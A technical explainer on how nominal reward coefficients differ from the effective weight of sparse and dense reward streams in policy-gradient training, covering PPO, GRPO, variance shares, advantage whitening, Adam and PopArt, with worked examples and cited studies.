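# Reward Normalization and the Effective Weight of Sparse and Dense Rewards

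## Two reward streams in one policy update

In reinforcement learning, a system acts according to a *policy*, a rule that gives each possible action a probability. A scoring procedure returns a number, the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the policy so that actions with high rewards become more likely. Developers train robots, game-playing programs and large language models this way. They often want more than one thing from the same system, or have more than one way of scoring it, so they add several rewards together, each multiplied by its own coefficient.

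Consider an agent that does household chores in a text simulator. When the episode ends, a program checks whether the mug is clean and on the right shelf, and pays 1 if it is and 0 if it is not. The developer trusts that check, but it comes once in perhaps thirty steps. A small language model therefore judges every step as well and scores it between 0 and 1. The judge is cheap and sometimes wrong. Training uses the blend

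R = w_s r_s + w_d r_d

where r_s is the sparse reward from the final check and r_d the dense reward from the judge, a reward that varies on nearly every step. Each of the two is a *reward stream*, and the coefficients w_s and w_d are their *nominal weights*. A developer who sets them to 1 and 0.1 presumably means the final check to lead and the judge to help.

Real systems look much like this. In *RLAnything* (2026), which covers computer-use, text-game and coding agents, the final outcome contributes +1 or −1, and each step adds λ times the average of several +1 or −1 verdicts from a reward model, with λ = 1 by default. In the *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (2026), a language model scores a phone-operating agent's whole attempt and rates each action +1 if it is necessary, 0 if it is harmless but useless, and −1 if it pushes the task off course.

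The main argument for the dense stream is speed. Training on end-of-episode rewards alone often converges slowly, according to *RSPO* (2026), a paper on agents that act over many turns. A final score also assigns credit poorly, because a solution that goes wrong only in its last line loses credit for all its good lines too. And if a model almost never succeeds, the final check has almost nothing to reward, which is why *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) tries partial credit for near misses. The drawback, which *RSPO* warns about, is that process rewards and outcome rewards can be inconsistent. When they are, the relative influence of the two streams determines which one the policy follows.

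### Three meanings of "sparse"

Researchers use "sparse" for rewards with quite different problems. Most often the term refers to when the reward arrives. In *AdaStep* (2026), the reward is 0 at every step except the last, where it is 1 for success and 0 otherwise. Such a reward need not be rare, because a model that solves half its maths problems receives a 1 half the time.

A reward can also be sparse because the policy seldom earns it, regardless of when it arrives. *Utilizing and Calibrating Hindsight Process Rewards via Reinforcement with Mutual Information Self-Evaluation* (2026) describes tasks in which only the few actions that complete part of the task receive a nonzero reward. This sparsity is a problem because the training algorithm can't distinguish most attempts from one another.

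Some rewards exist for only some episodes. If human reviewers grade one attempt in twenty, the rewards for the other nineteen are unknown, not zero. Code that fills the gaps with zeros trains the policy as though every unreviewed attempt had failed.

"Dense" is also a matter of degree. A reward at the end of each reasoning step is dense compared with a single final score, but it is zero on most tokens (the word fragments a language model produces one at a time).

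### From reward to policy gradient

An algorithm that wants more reward needs to know which way to change the policy's parameters. The environment is usually a black box, so it cannot differentiate the reward itself. It can differentiate the probability that the policy gave to the action it took. The policy gradient rests on that fact. In the form that Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, derive for REINFORCE, the oldest algorithm of the family, it reads

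∇J = E[ Σ_t G_t ∇ log π(a_t | s_t) ]

Here J is the expected total reward, s_t is the state at step t, a_t is the action taken in that state, and π(a_t | s_t) is the probability of that action. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token. The gradient ∇ log π(a_t | s_t) is the direction in parameter space that makes the action more likely. G_t determines how far the update moves in that direction, and a negative G_t reverses the move.

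G_t is the *return*, the sum of rewards from step t onward:

G_t = r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks later rewards. Language-model training often sets it to 1, so a single reward at the end gives every token the same return. The return at step t excludes earlier rewards because the action at t could not have caused them. OpenAI's *Part 3*, a tutorial chapter on policy optimization, explains that their contribution to the policy gradient would average to zero and only add noise.

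The return and the policy gradient are both linear in the reward. If the reward is a weighted sum of a sparse and a dense reward, with weights w_s and w_d, the return is the same weighted sum of the two returns, and the gradient is w_s times the gradient for the sparse reward plus w_d times the gradient for the dense one. The weights scale these two gradients but do not determine how large each one is before scaling.

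The expected policy gradient scales with the differences between the actions' rewards and doesn't change when a constant is added to all of them. Suppose a policy chooses between actions A and B with equal probability, and increasing one parameter makes A more likely and B less likely, so that the gradient of the log-probability is +0.5 for A and −0.5 for B. If the reward is 1 for A and 0 for B, the expected gradient is ½ × 1 × 0.5 + ½ × 0 × (−0.5) = 0.25. Adding 10 to both rewards gives ½ × 11 × 0.5 + ½ × 10 × (−0.5), which is still 0.25. Multiplying both original rewards by 10 instead gives 2.5.

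The added constant vanishes because it multiplies ∇ log π, which averages to zero over actions drawn from the policy in a given state. That average is zero because the action probabilities sum to 1 whatever the parameters are. Any quantity that depends on the state but not on the action vanishes for the same reason. A bonus added at every step does not vanish if the policy can influence how long an episode lasts, because longer episodes collect more of it.

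Adding a constant to the rewards does affect the noise in the gradient estimate. With 10 added, a single sample in the example gives a gradient of 5.5 or −5, and it takes many samples for the average to settle near 0.25. Subtracting 0.5 from the original rewards makes either sample give exactly 0.25. A quantity subtracted to reduce noise is called a *baseline*. The usual choice is the expected return from the current state, written V(s). The result of the subtraction is the *advantage*, which measures how much better an action did than the policy's average from that state.

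Multiplying a reward by a constant is different, because the designer chooses the reward's unit. *VH-GPO* (2026), a method for training language-model agents, gives a reward of 10 for a finished household task, where *AdaStep* gives 1. In the plain policy gradient with a single reward stream, a factor of ten acts much like a larger learning rate. When there are two streams, multiplying one of them by ten changes their relative weight, exactly as multiplying its nominal weight by ten would. A coefficient of 0.1 therefore means little without the scale of the reward it multiplies.

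### A learned baseline: PPO

The exact value of V(s) is unknown, and training methods differ mainly in how they estimate it. Actor-critic methods train a second network, the critic, to predict it, while the policy is the actor. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced the best-known of these methods, proximal policy optimization (PPO).

One round of PPO begins with the current policy acting for a fixed number of steps, often in many copies at once, while the program records states, actions and rewards. At each step the algorithm computes the critic's error,

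δ_t = r_t + γ V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

which is the reward that arrived plus what the critic expects from the next state, minus what it expected from this one. The advantage estimate adds up these errors from step t onward and shrinks each later one by a further factor of γλ. With λ = 0 only the immediate error counts, so the estimate has little noise but inherits the critic's mistakes. With λ = 1 it relies on the rewards that actually followed.

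The algorithm then takes several passes over the same data, which is risky because the policy moves away from the one that produced the data. PPO tracks the ratio between the new and old probability of each action. Once the ratio leaves a band such as 0.8 to 1.2 in the direction that the advantage favours, the action stops contributing to the gradient. On seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with this clipping and −0.39 without any such limit. Meanwhile, the critic trains on the squared difference between its predictions and the observed returns. The next round starts with fresh data.

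A critic, or value function, and a reward model can both be language models that output a number at every token. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) distinguishes them by their training targets. An outcome reward model learns from fixed labels to predict whether a response will end in a correct answer. A value function learns to predict how much reward the current policy will still collect, so its targets change as the policy changes.

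With two streams, r_t in the formula for δ_t is their blend. In the household example, r_t contains only the judge's weighted score on most steps, and the result of the final check is added on the last step. A single critic predicts the return of the combined reward. Many developers have trained on such a blend without thinking of it as one. For example, in standard PPO training on human preferences, as Wang and colleagues describe it, r_t combines the reward model's score with a penalty on every token for drifting from the original model, and the penalty has its own coefficient.

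### A group baseline: GRPO

A critic for a language model is typically about as large as the policy, which makes it expensive in memory and computation. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) does without one. For each prompt the current policy produces G complete responses, or *rollouts*, and a verifier or reward model gives each a total reward R_i. The average of the group takes the place of the critic's prediction, and the algorithm then divides by the group's standard deviation:

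A_i = (R_i − mean(R_1, …, R_G)) / std(R_1, …, R_G)

The standard deviation is the population one, with G in the denominator. Every token in rollout i receives the same advantage A_i, and the update uses the same clipped ratio as PPO. Any penalty for drifting from the original model is a separate term in the objective, not part of the reward.

If two of eight rollouts succeed, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each success gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If all eight fail or all eight succeed, every R_i equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to the policy gradient. Raising the reward for success from 1 to 10 doesn't change the advantages in the mixed group, because the mean and the standard deviation grow by the same factor. Scaling the reward therefore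 has no effect here, unlike in the plain policy gradient, as long as it applies to the whole reward.

A dense stream can join a group-based method before the normalization or after it. *RLAnything* adds the streams first and then standardizes the sum, comparing rollouts at the same step number. Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, kept the GRPO advantage for the final answer and added a separate term to each token's advantage, multiplied by a weight α. Their dense reward came from cutting each solution at five points, sampling continuations from every cut, and crediting each segment with the change in the fraction that reached the right answer. They centred and normalized this term before applying α, so the weight acted on a stream whose size they had already controlled. (Dense does not always mean cheap: in their main setting, with four continuations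 per cut, the continuations used 91% of all generated tokens.)

When Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model, was trained on mathematics problems for equal numbers of updates, dense-reward weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 all gave results equivalent to ordinary GRPO within 3 percentage points. Ordinary GRPO itself gained only 5.6 points, so that margin could hide a modest benefit or harm. A weight of 5 lowered the result by 12.4 points, even though the dense reward's update still pointed almost exactly the same way as an independent estimate of the direction that raises accuracy. The model's output also became more random and its policy moved far from its starting point, which Singh and colleagues consider consistent with over-optimization of the dense reward. If they are right, too high a weight can make a dense reward harmful even when its direction is sound.

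### Is 0.1 a tenth?

Under the formulas above, coefficients of 1 and 0.1 in the household example do not guarantee that the judge has a tenth of the final check's influence on the policy. The coefficient multiplies a reward, but the policy update depends on how far that reward is from its baseline. On a chore that the agent never finishes, the final check gives a reward of 0 every time. Once the baseline reflects this, the check contributes nothing at any coefficient, and the whole update comes from the judge despite its coefficient of 0.1. In GRPO, dividing by the standard deviation then cancels the 0.1 as well.

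The developer therefore cares about a stream's *effective weight*, the share of the policy update that the stream accounts for. One can measure it as the stream's share of the variance of the advantages. The effective weight can differ from the nominal weight by a large factor, and it can change during training even if the coefficients stay fixed.

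## Why a coefficient does not fix a stream's influence

Examiners who add up test scores have the same problem as developers who add up rewards. Suppose a course grade is the average of an essay mark and a multiple-choice mark. Nearly everyone gets between 60 and 65 on the essay, while the multiple-choice marks run from 20 to 95. The class ranking then follows the multiple-choice test almost exactly, although each part has a weight of one half.

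*Ratings and rankings* (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2011) traces the term "effective weight" to work on test scores that Stanley and Wang published in 1968 and 1970. The paper is about composite indicators, such as university league tables, in which a component's influence can differ widely from its nominal weight. In the 2008 Times Higher Education ranking, recruiters' opinions had a nominal weight of 0.10 and the teacher-student ratio had 0.20, but their squared correlations with a university's final score were 0.45 and 0.19, respectively.

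### The variance share

Stanley and Wang's formula carries over to rewards unchanged. The combined reward is R = Σ_k w_k r_k. Its variance, the average squared deviation from the mean, is the covariance of R with itself. (The covariance of two quantities is the average product of their deviations, and it is positive if they tend to rise together.) Covariance is linear in each argument, so the first R can be split into its streams:

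Var(R) = Cov(Σ_k w_k r_k, R) = Σ_k w_k Cov(r_k, R)

Dividing both sides by Var(R) leaves 1 on the left and one term per stream on the right. That term is the stream's variance share:

e_k = w_k Cov(r_k, R) / Var(R)

The shares always sum to 1. Within a GRPO group, they are the same for the advantages as for the rewards, because subtracting the group mean changes no covariance and the division by the standard deviation cancels. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) makes the related point that this division rescales a whole group by one factor and preserves the relative weights of the streams. It gives an example with four rollouts and three rewards with equal coefficients, in which the third reward's variance is 14.17 out of a total of 15.55, or 91%. Adding that reward's covariances with the other two brings its share to 93%. The other two rewards vary much less and account for the remaining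 7%.

Only variance among rollouts for the same prompt contributes to a stream's influence in GRPO. A judge might score easy prompts high and hard prompts low, yet give every rollout for any one prompt the same score. Its scores would vary widely across the batch, but GRPO subtracts each prompt's mean score, which removes all of that variation.

A bonus that compares rollouts with one another can lose influence in a similar way. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) analyses such rewards, including bonuses that depend on pairs of rollouts. In a group of two, both rollouts receive the same pairwise bonus, so subtracting the mean removes it whatever its coefficient. GRPO keeps 1/3 of the bonus's coefficient in groups of four and 3/7 in groups of eight, so a developer can compensate by multiplying the coefficient by 3 or 7/3. With the best coefficient found by grid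 search, GRPO recovered on average 11% of the optimal objective with groups of two, 89% with groups of four and 96% with groups of eight.

### Correlated and opposed streams

With one sparse and one dense stream, write a = w_s σ_s and b = w_d σ_d for the two weighted standard deviations and ρ for the correlation between the streams. The share of the sparse stream is then

e_s = (a² + ρab) / (a² + b² + 2ρab)

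If the sparse and dense streams are uncorrelated and have standard deviations a and b after scaling by their coefficients, their shares of the total reward's variance are in the ratio a² to b². If their standard deviations are equal before scaling, coefficients of 1 for the sparse stream and 0.1 for the dense stream therefore give the dense stream about 1% of the variance, not 10%. Squaring also reduces the share of a stream that varies little. If a is a third of b, the sparse stream has a share of 10%.

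Positive correlation between the streams reduces this imbalance. The term 2ρab depends on both streams, and the formula gives half of it to each. With a still a third of b, the sparse share rises from 10% at ρ = 0 to 25% at ρ = 1. At ρ = 1 the two streams rank all rollouts identically, and the split between them is only an accounting convention.

When there are three or more streams, those that are positively correlated with one another gain influence at the expense of the rest. Paruolo and colleagues imagine a dean who averages scores for publications, teaching and administration, each with a weight of one third. If publications have a variance of 7, the other two have a variance of 1, and all three are uncorrelated, publications account for 7/9 of the variance of the average and the others for 1/9 each. (The 2011 text prints a squared correlation of 1/63 for teaching and for administration,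 which should be 1/9.) If the dean standardizes the scores so that each has a variance of 1, but teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7, those two account for 39% of the variance each and publications for 23%. In the same way, two judges whose scores are positively correlated outweigh a third reward, even after a developer has equalized all the standard deviations.

A stream's share can be negative when the stream is negatively correlated with another. Suppose the household agent's judge gives higher scores to long, careful-looking attempts, and these rarely finish the chore. Let both coefficients be 1, the standard deviations 0.2 for the final check and 0.6 for the judge's total, and the correlation −0.5. The final check's share is then −7% and the judge's is 107%. The final check adds 1 to the reward for a success, but successful attempts score on average 1.5 lower with the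 judge, so their combined reward is on average 0.5 lower than that of failures. Training on this blend tends to make success less likely, even though the final check has a positive coefficient.

Paruolo and colleagues object to the formula because these negative values cannot be portions of the variance. They prefer a measure that is never negative, the fraction by which the variance of the total would shrink, on average, if one component were held fixed. When the relationship is linear, this equals the squared correlation between the component and the total. That may well be the better choice for a league table, but in training the sign is useful because a squared correlation does not show whether the policy is following a stream or working against it.

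### The share drifts with the success rate

A reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure has a variance of p(1 − p), where p is the probability of success. This variance is small when either success or failure is rare. If this sparse reward is added to an uncorrelated dense reward with a standard deviation of 0.5, and both have a coefficient of 1, the sparse reward's share of the total variance is p(1 − p) / (p(1 − p) + 0.25).

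| Success rate | Variance of the sparse reward | Sparse share | Dense share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0% | 100% |
| 2% | 0.0196 | 7% | 93% |
| 10% | 0.09 | 26% | 74% |
| 50% | 0.25 | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 0.09 | 26% | 74% |
| 98% | 0.0196 | 7% | 93% |

The coefficients stay fixed here, but the sparse reward's share of the variance still goes from 7% to 50% and back as the policy learns. To give both rewards equal shares at a success rate of 2%, a developer would need to raise the sparse coefficient to about 3.6. If training then brought the success rate to 50%, the same coefficient would give the sparse reward 93% of the variance.

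The table assumes that the dense reward's standard deviation is fixed and that the judge's scores are uncorrelated with success. In practice, the standard deviation usually changes during training, and a useful judge's scores should be correlated with success. The table's success rates are also for a single prompt, not an average across prompts. If a policy always solves half of its prompts and never solves the other half, its average success rate is 50%, but the sparse reward has no variance within any group.

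The lower rows describe a policy that has nearly mastered its task. *AWPO* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a paper on training models to use tools, describes the same stage. As training proceeds, the outputs become less diverse and the variance of the advantage from rule-based outcome rewards approaches zero. The paper gives this as a reason to add a judge's score for the quality of the reasoning, which still differs between outputs. The low variance is also a reason for caution, because the update then depends mostly on the judge's score, the less trusted stream.

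Changing the coefficients may only delay an auxiliary reward's takeover. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) found that under GRPO the coefficients changed when an auxiliary reward took over, but not where training ended. The paper's analysis suggests that this is because prompts differ in how the main and auxiliary rewards relate, so a single coefficient would have to be safe for the worst prompt in the mix, and for some mixes the only safe value is zero.

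### Variance is not direction

Variance share measures how much a stream spreads the advantages. It does not measure whether that spread has anything to do with the policy's choices. To see the difference, take one prompt x, treat the whole response y as a single action, and write z for ∇ log π(y | x). The expected gradient of stream k is w_k E[r_k z]. Because z averages to zero, E[r_k] E[z] is also zero, and subtracting it changes nothing:

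g_k = w_k (E[r_k z] − E[r_k] E[z]) = w_k Cov(r_k, z)

The expected gradient is therefore a covariance, with one entry for each parameter. A reward moves the policy in expectation only to the extent that it covaries with something the parameters control. If a judge gives every response a random score, the scores have variance but no covariance with z, so their expected gradient is zero.

The variance of a reward still limits its gradient. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the covariance of two quantities is never larger than the product of their standard deviations. Let u be the vector of length 1 that points along g_k. Then u·z is the rate at which the log-probability of a response rises as the parameters move in that direction, and

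‖g_k‖ = w_k Cov(r_k, u·z) ≤ |w_k| σ_k sd(u·z)

The earlier example with actions A and B shows that this cap can be tight or loose. There, z is +0.5 or −0.5 and the reward is 1 or 0, so both standard deviations are 0.5 and the cap is 0.25, which is exactly the expected gradient. If a coin flip then adds 2 to the reward or subtracts 2 from it, the reward's standard deviation rises to 2.06 and the cap to 1.03, but the expected gradient is still 0.25.

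Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues built a test problem in *MO-GRPO* (2025) in which three rewards depend on almost the same underlying values but carry noise with standard deviations of 10, 1 and 0.1. The noisiest reward supplies nearly all the variance but no extra information about which action is best.

Noise affects an actual run because developers estimate the gradient from a limited number of rollouts. In each batch, some responses receive high scores by chance, and the update makes those responses more likely. Lin and colleagues bound the variance of the gradient estimate by a constant times the variance of the advantages, divided by the batch size. A noisy stream thus causes random changes to the policy, which larger batches reduce.

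Researchers disagree about how much higher reward variance helps. *MMR1* (2025), a paper on training models that reason over images and text, claims that prompts with higher reward variance guarantee larger expected improvements under GRPO. That can't be true of every reward, since the random judge above produces plenty of variance and no improvement. The claim is more plausible when the reward is a fixed function of the response, such as a check against a known answer, because all of the variance then comes from differences between the policy's responses.

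Lin and colleagues take a more qualified view. Their bound on the squared gradient contains the variance of the advantages multiplied by the squared correlation between the advantages and z, so extra variance helps only if enough of that correlation remains. They warn that a judge's errors mainly add noise, and their method limits how much variance the judge may contribute. Their main theorem gives this warning less support than it appears to, because it sets an upper limit on the expected improvement, and that limit rises with noise. The same smoothness assumption also yields a lower limit, which justifies the warning because it falls as noise increases.

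The case for worrying about low variance is firmer. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved that the expected gradient for a prompt is at most

6 L γ σ^(2/3)

where σ is the standard deviation of the reward for that prompt, L is the length of the output in tokens, and γ measures how strongly the network's raw outputs respond to its parameters. Rewards lie between −1 and 1. The bound holds whether the average reward is excellent or terrible, so a prompt on which the model always does badly produces almost no gradient.

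Cauchy–Schwarz gives the same conclusion with a shorter proof. The softmax function turns a network's raw outputs into probabilities, and the gradient of one token's log-probability with respect to those outputs has length at most √2. The length of z is therefore at most √2 L γ, and the length of the expected gradient is at most √2 L γ σ. At σ = 0.001, this bound is about 0.0014 L γ, compared with 0.06 L γ for the published bound.

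Razin and colleagues also looked for such prompts in GRUE, a benchmark for training language models with reinforcement learning. Three of its seven datasets contained many prompts whose rewards were nearly constant but poor under the pretrained model. Reinforcement learning improved the rewards on those prompts only a little.

Adam, the usual optimizer, does not correct this, because it rescales the combined gradient of the whole batch. Razin and colleagues point out that a prompt with a tiny gradient therefore remains negligible beside the other prompts, and they used Adam in all their experiments. The same reasoning applies to reward streams, because the optimizer receives only the sum of their gradients and cannot restore the influence of a stream whose gradient was small within that sum.

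### Three ways to measure influence

The variance share e_k describes where the differences among the advantages come from. Developers can also compute the correlation between a stream and the advantage, which shows whether rollouts that score well on that stream tend to be reinforced. Ichihara and colleagues state their theorems about GRPO in terms of this correlation. Finally, they can compare gradients. If g is the sum of the streams' gradients, the gradient share of stream k is

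h_k = (g_k · g) / ‖g‖²

The gradient share of stream k is the component of its gradient g_k along the combined gradient g, divided by the length of g. Like the variance shares, the gradient shares sum to 1 and can be negative. If the optimizer moves the parameters along another direction Δ, as Adam generally does, the corresponding share is (g_k · Δ) / (g · Δ).

The three measures can disagree completely. In the earlier example with actions A and B, suppose both coefficients are 1, the final check gives 1 for A and 0 for B, and a judge gives 1 or 0 by coin flip.

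| Measure | Final check | Coin-flip judge | What it describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance share | 50% | 50% | source of the spread in advantages |
| Correlation with the advantage | 0.71 | 0.71 | whether high scorers are reinforced |
| Share of the expected gradient | 100% | 0% | what moves the policy on average |

The first two measures have the same values for the streams, although the judge contributes only noise. If the developer also records a copy of the final check with a coefficient of zero, the copy's variance share and gradient share are both zero, but its correlation with the advantage is still 0.71. This is because rollouts that do well on the copy also do well on the original. In general, the variance share equals the correlation multiplied by w_k σ_k / σ_R, where σ_R is the standard deviation of the combined reward. The correlation can therefore show whether training favours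 some quality, but not which reward is responsible.

Of the three measures, the gradient share comes closest to measuring a stream's influence on the policy, but it takes the most compute because it requires a separate gradient for each stream. It is unreliable on small batches, where even a judge that scores at random produces a gradient by chance. A high gradient share also doesn't mean that a stream improves the policy. For example, a judge that prefers long answers consistently pushes the policy toward longer answers, which may not be better.

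### When unequal influence is correct

Sometimes a stream should have a small share of the variance. Suppose a delivery company trains a routing policy on two rewards, fuel saved and late fees avoided, both in dollars. Across routes, fuel costs have a standard deviation of $100 and late fees have a standard deviation of $1. With equal coefficients and no correlation, late fees account for about 0.01% of the total reward's variance, which is appropriate because very little money depends on them. If the company divided each reward by its standard deviation, the policy would learn to burn up to $100 of fuel to avoid $1 in fees.

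The ratio of two coefficients in a weighted sum is an exchange rate, the amount by which one component must rise to offset a one-unit fall in the other, as Paruolo and colleagues note for composite indicators. The plain policy gradient preserves these rates because it follows the expected value of the weighted sum. Equalizing the variances replaces them with rates that change as the variances change. In the success-rate example, dividing each stream by its standard deviation makes one success worth about 3.6 points of dense reward when the policy succeeds 2% of the time, and 1 point when it succeeds half the time.

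This objection is stronger when the reward's units have a meaning outside the training run, as dollars do. A language model's score between 0 and 1 usually has no such meaning, and a coefficient of 0.1 on it is more often a guess at a suitable influence than a considered judgment of what the score is worth relative to other rewards. In that case, there is no particular reason to preserve the exchange rate that the coefficient sets.

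Even when the units are meaningful, a small share only shows that the current policy's rollouts differ little on that stream. The policy may still have much to gain from it. For example, an agent that finishes 2% of its chores could gain more from the final check than from any improvement in the judge's score, but about 85% of groups of eight rollouts would contain no success if the attempts are independent. The policy may therefore learn very slowly even though the blend correctly reflects what the developer values. A developer might then reasonably change the influence of the streams to speed up learning, although this means optimizing something other than the stated objective for a while.

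A target for influence needs to specify how influence is measured. If two streams are not perfectly negatively correlated, positive coefficients can produce any split of the variance between them. Targets for squared correlation are harder to meet, and Paruolo and colleagues found that correlations among the components made the declared importance unattainable in most of the indices they examined. For example, if two streams have a correlation of 0.7, a developer who sets the second one's coefficient to zero still leaves it with a squared correlation of 0.49 with the total. Only a negative coefficient could lower that value relative to the first stream's.

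## Return scaling, advantage whitening and PopArt in actor-critic training

Actor-critic code usually adds the reward streams and rescales the sum, often at several points, to keep the updates at a size the optimizer can handle. It rarely sets a target for each stream's influence.

Return scaling is one such step. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, described how the standard PPO code from OpenAI does it. After each step the program updates a discounted sum of the rewards so far,

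c_t = γ c_{t−1} + r_t

and divides r_t by the standard deviation of all the values of c up to that point. The sum looks backwards because the rewards that make up the true return have not arrived yet. The code does not subtract a mean from the reward, since subtracting a constant at every step would change how much the policy gains from a long episode.

If r_t is the blend w_s r_s + w_d r_d, dividing it by σ gives (w_s/σ) r_s + (w_d/σ) r_d. Both coefficients change by the same factor, so the variance shares stay the same. Clipping can change these shares. The same PPO code limits rewards to a preset range, usually −5 to 5 or −10 to 10. Suppose it clips to ±10 after scaling, and σ is 0.05 because only the dense stream has contributed so far. A first success worth 1 then becomes 20 after scaling and 10 after clipping, which halves its value relative to the dense stream.

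### Whitening and the batch without a success

Many implementations also rescale the advantages. For every batch they compute the mean μ_A and the standard deviation σ_A of all the advantages and replace each advantage with

Ã_t = (A_t − μ_A) / (σ_A + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. This batch normalization of advantages, or whitening, gives the advantages a standard deviation of 1 in every batch. Like return scaling, it divides both streams by one number and cannot change their shares within a batch.

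Whitening does change how much one batch counts relative to another. Suppose the household agent's weighted advantages have a standard deviation of 0.5 for the final check and 0.05 for the judge whenever a batch contains successes, and the two are uncorrelated. Then σ_A is about 0.5, and after whitening the judge's part has a standard deviation of 0.1 and accounts for 1% of the variance. In a batch without any successes, and with a critic that has learned to predict none, the final check contributes nothing and σ_A is 0.05. Whitening then raises the judge's part to a standard deviation of 1, so the judge's scores have ten times as much effect on the policy update, although they are no more informative.

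Early in training most batches may look like this. If nine batches in ten contain no success, and the standard deviation serves as a rough measure of push, the judge's pushes over ten batches add up to about 9 and those of the final check to about 1. Without whitening, both would add up to 0.5. (GRPO divides within each group instead of each batch, so there the same thing happens prompt by prompt.)

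Larger batches make the problem rarer. At a success rate of 2%, a batch of 64 independent episodes contains no success 27% of the time, while a batch of 1,024 almost always contains at least one. Many PPO programs split each batch into minibatches, one for each optimizer step, and compute the mean and standard deviation on each minibatch. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that these estimates are noisy when minibatches are small, and gives this as one reason PPO is often more stable with large batches.

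According to the same text, whitening changes the direction of the exact gradient. Dividing a single batch's gradient by a positive number preserves its direction, but when the divisor differs between batches, the average gradient changes direction, and in the example it turns toward the judge.

### Adam and the overall scale

Adam also rescales gradients. It keeps a running average of each parameter's gradient and another of the squared gradient, and moves the parameter in proportion to the first average divided by the square root of the second. If every gradient doubles, the step stays almost the same.

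Schaul, Ostrovski and colleagues (2021), in *Return-based Scaling*, measured this effect on 12 Atari games. Large losses of very different sizes led to parameter updates of about the same size. Losses below about 1 led to smaller updates, because a small constant in Adam's denominator then matters. With simpler optimizers that do not rescale gradients, the agent played about as well as random moves, whatever the learning rate.

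Adam reduces the need for return scaling or whitening to control the overall size of the policy's steps. But Adam usually averages squared gradients over roughly the last 1,000 updates, whereas whitening uses a single batch. If an occasional batch contains no success, its gradient is small, and Adam alone turns it into a small step. Whitening enlarges that gradient before Adam is applied. If successes are missing for thousands of updates, Adam's denominator also shrinks, and the dense reward produces full-sized steps even without whitening.

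### Evidence on return scaling and whitening

The older ablations, which used robot simulators and navigation games, disagree. Engstrom and colleagues tested all 16 combinations of four implementation choices: reward scaling, clipping of the critic's updates, network initialization, and a decaying learning rate. They trained five agents per combination on each of two simulated robots, using the best learning rate for that combination. The best results required three of the choices, including reward scaling. In a larger comparison, with at least 80 agents per score, standard PPO scored 3,292 on the Walker2d robot, while a version without reward scaling and several other features scored 2,735. Because the versions differed in several features, the gap does not measure the effect of reward scaling alone.

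*What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020) tested normalizing the critic's targets separately from whitening the advantages. Normalizing the targets was crucial on two simulated robots, helped slightly on two more and significantly hurt performance on Walker2d. Whitening the advantages in each minibatch made little difference.

*How to Train PointGoal Navigation Agents on a (Sample and Compute) Budget* (2020) found that whitening was harmful. It then tested a variant that never divides by less than 1 and takes its mean and standard deviation from moving averages over many minibatches. The floor of 1 prevents the magnification in the household example. With a small network, the variant beat ordinary whitening. It also beat no normalization when compute was limited, by 40.1 to 32.8 on a score that combines success with the directness of the route. When samples were limited,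 the two performed about equally, with the variant at 61.8 and no normalization at 63.2. With a larger network, the choice made no significant difference.

Later work on language models gives a clearer reason to be cautious about dividing by the standard deviation of rewards. In *Part I* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning for reasoning, models trained on easy problems soon gave nearly uniform answers. The standard deviation of the rewards in a batch became very small, and dividing by it produced excessive gradients and unstable training. Removing only the division, and still subtracting the batch mean, confirmed that it was the cause.

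Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, tested whitening with a learned critic. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve, so a sound method should reach a training reward near 100%. Training reward was comparable with and without whitening, but the model trained without it did better on a separate competition test. Advantages also stayed small without whitening, whereas the largest ones grew with whitening as the policy approached perfection. They suggest that advantages should shrink toward zero near the optimum, and that whitening turns the remaining estimation noise into a large training signal.

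They then trained on about 40,000 problems and compared their method with a critic-based baseline that whitened its advantages and let the critic predict values outside the possible range of rewards. Their method did neither and consistently performed better. A separate test on this dataset confirmed that restoring whitening made the advantages grow.

All this language-model evidence comes from training on a single reward. With both a sparse and a dense reward, when the sparse reward varies little or not at all across attempts, the remaining variation in the advantages includes the dense reward and noise, and whitening amplifies both. This can happen when every attempt fails or when nearly every attempt succeeds.

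### How PopArt changes the scale without changing the predictions

Changing the balance between reward streams requires a separate scale for each. But when the scale of the critic's targets changes, its existing predictions become wrong. Van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016) solved this problem with PopArt in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*. They wanted to use the same training settings for many Atari games. Rewards in Pong are never larger than 1, while a ghost in Ms. Pac-Man can be worth 1,600. Earlier agents clipped every reward to between −1 and 1, which made a ghost worth no more than a pellet.

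Let G be a value target, the return that the critic should learn to predict. For each new target, PopArt updates an average μ, an average square ν and a scale σ:

μ′ = (1 − β) μ + β G

ν′ = (1 − β) ν + β G²

σ′ = √(ν′ − μ′²)

The step size β is small, so μ and σ follow the mean and standard deviation of recent targets. The critic's last layer produces a normalized prediction n(s) = w·f(s) + b, where f(s) is the output of the layer below. The prediction in real units is

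V(s) = σ n(s) + μ

and training moves n(s) toward (G − μ)/σ, which has a typical size of about 1 in any game.

If μ and σ changed and nothing else did, V(s) would change in every state. PopArt therefore corrects the last layer at the same moment:

w′ = (σ/σ′) w

b′ = (σ b + μ − μ′) / σ′

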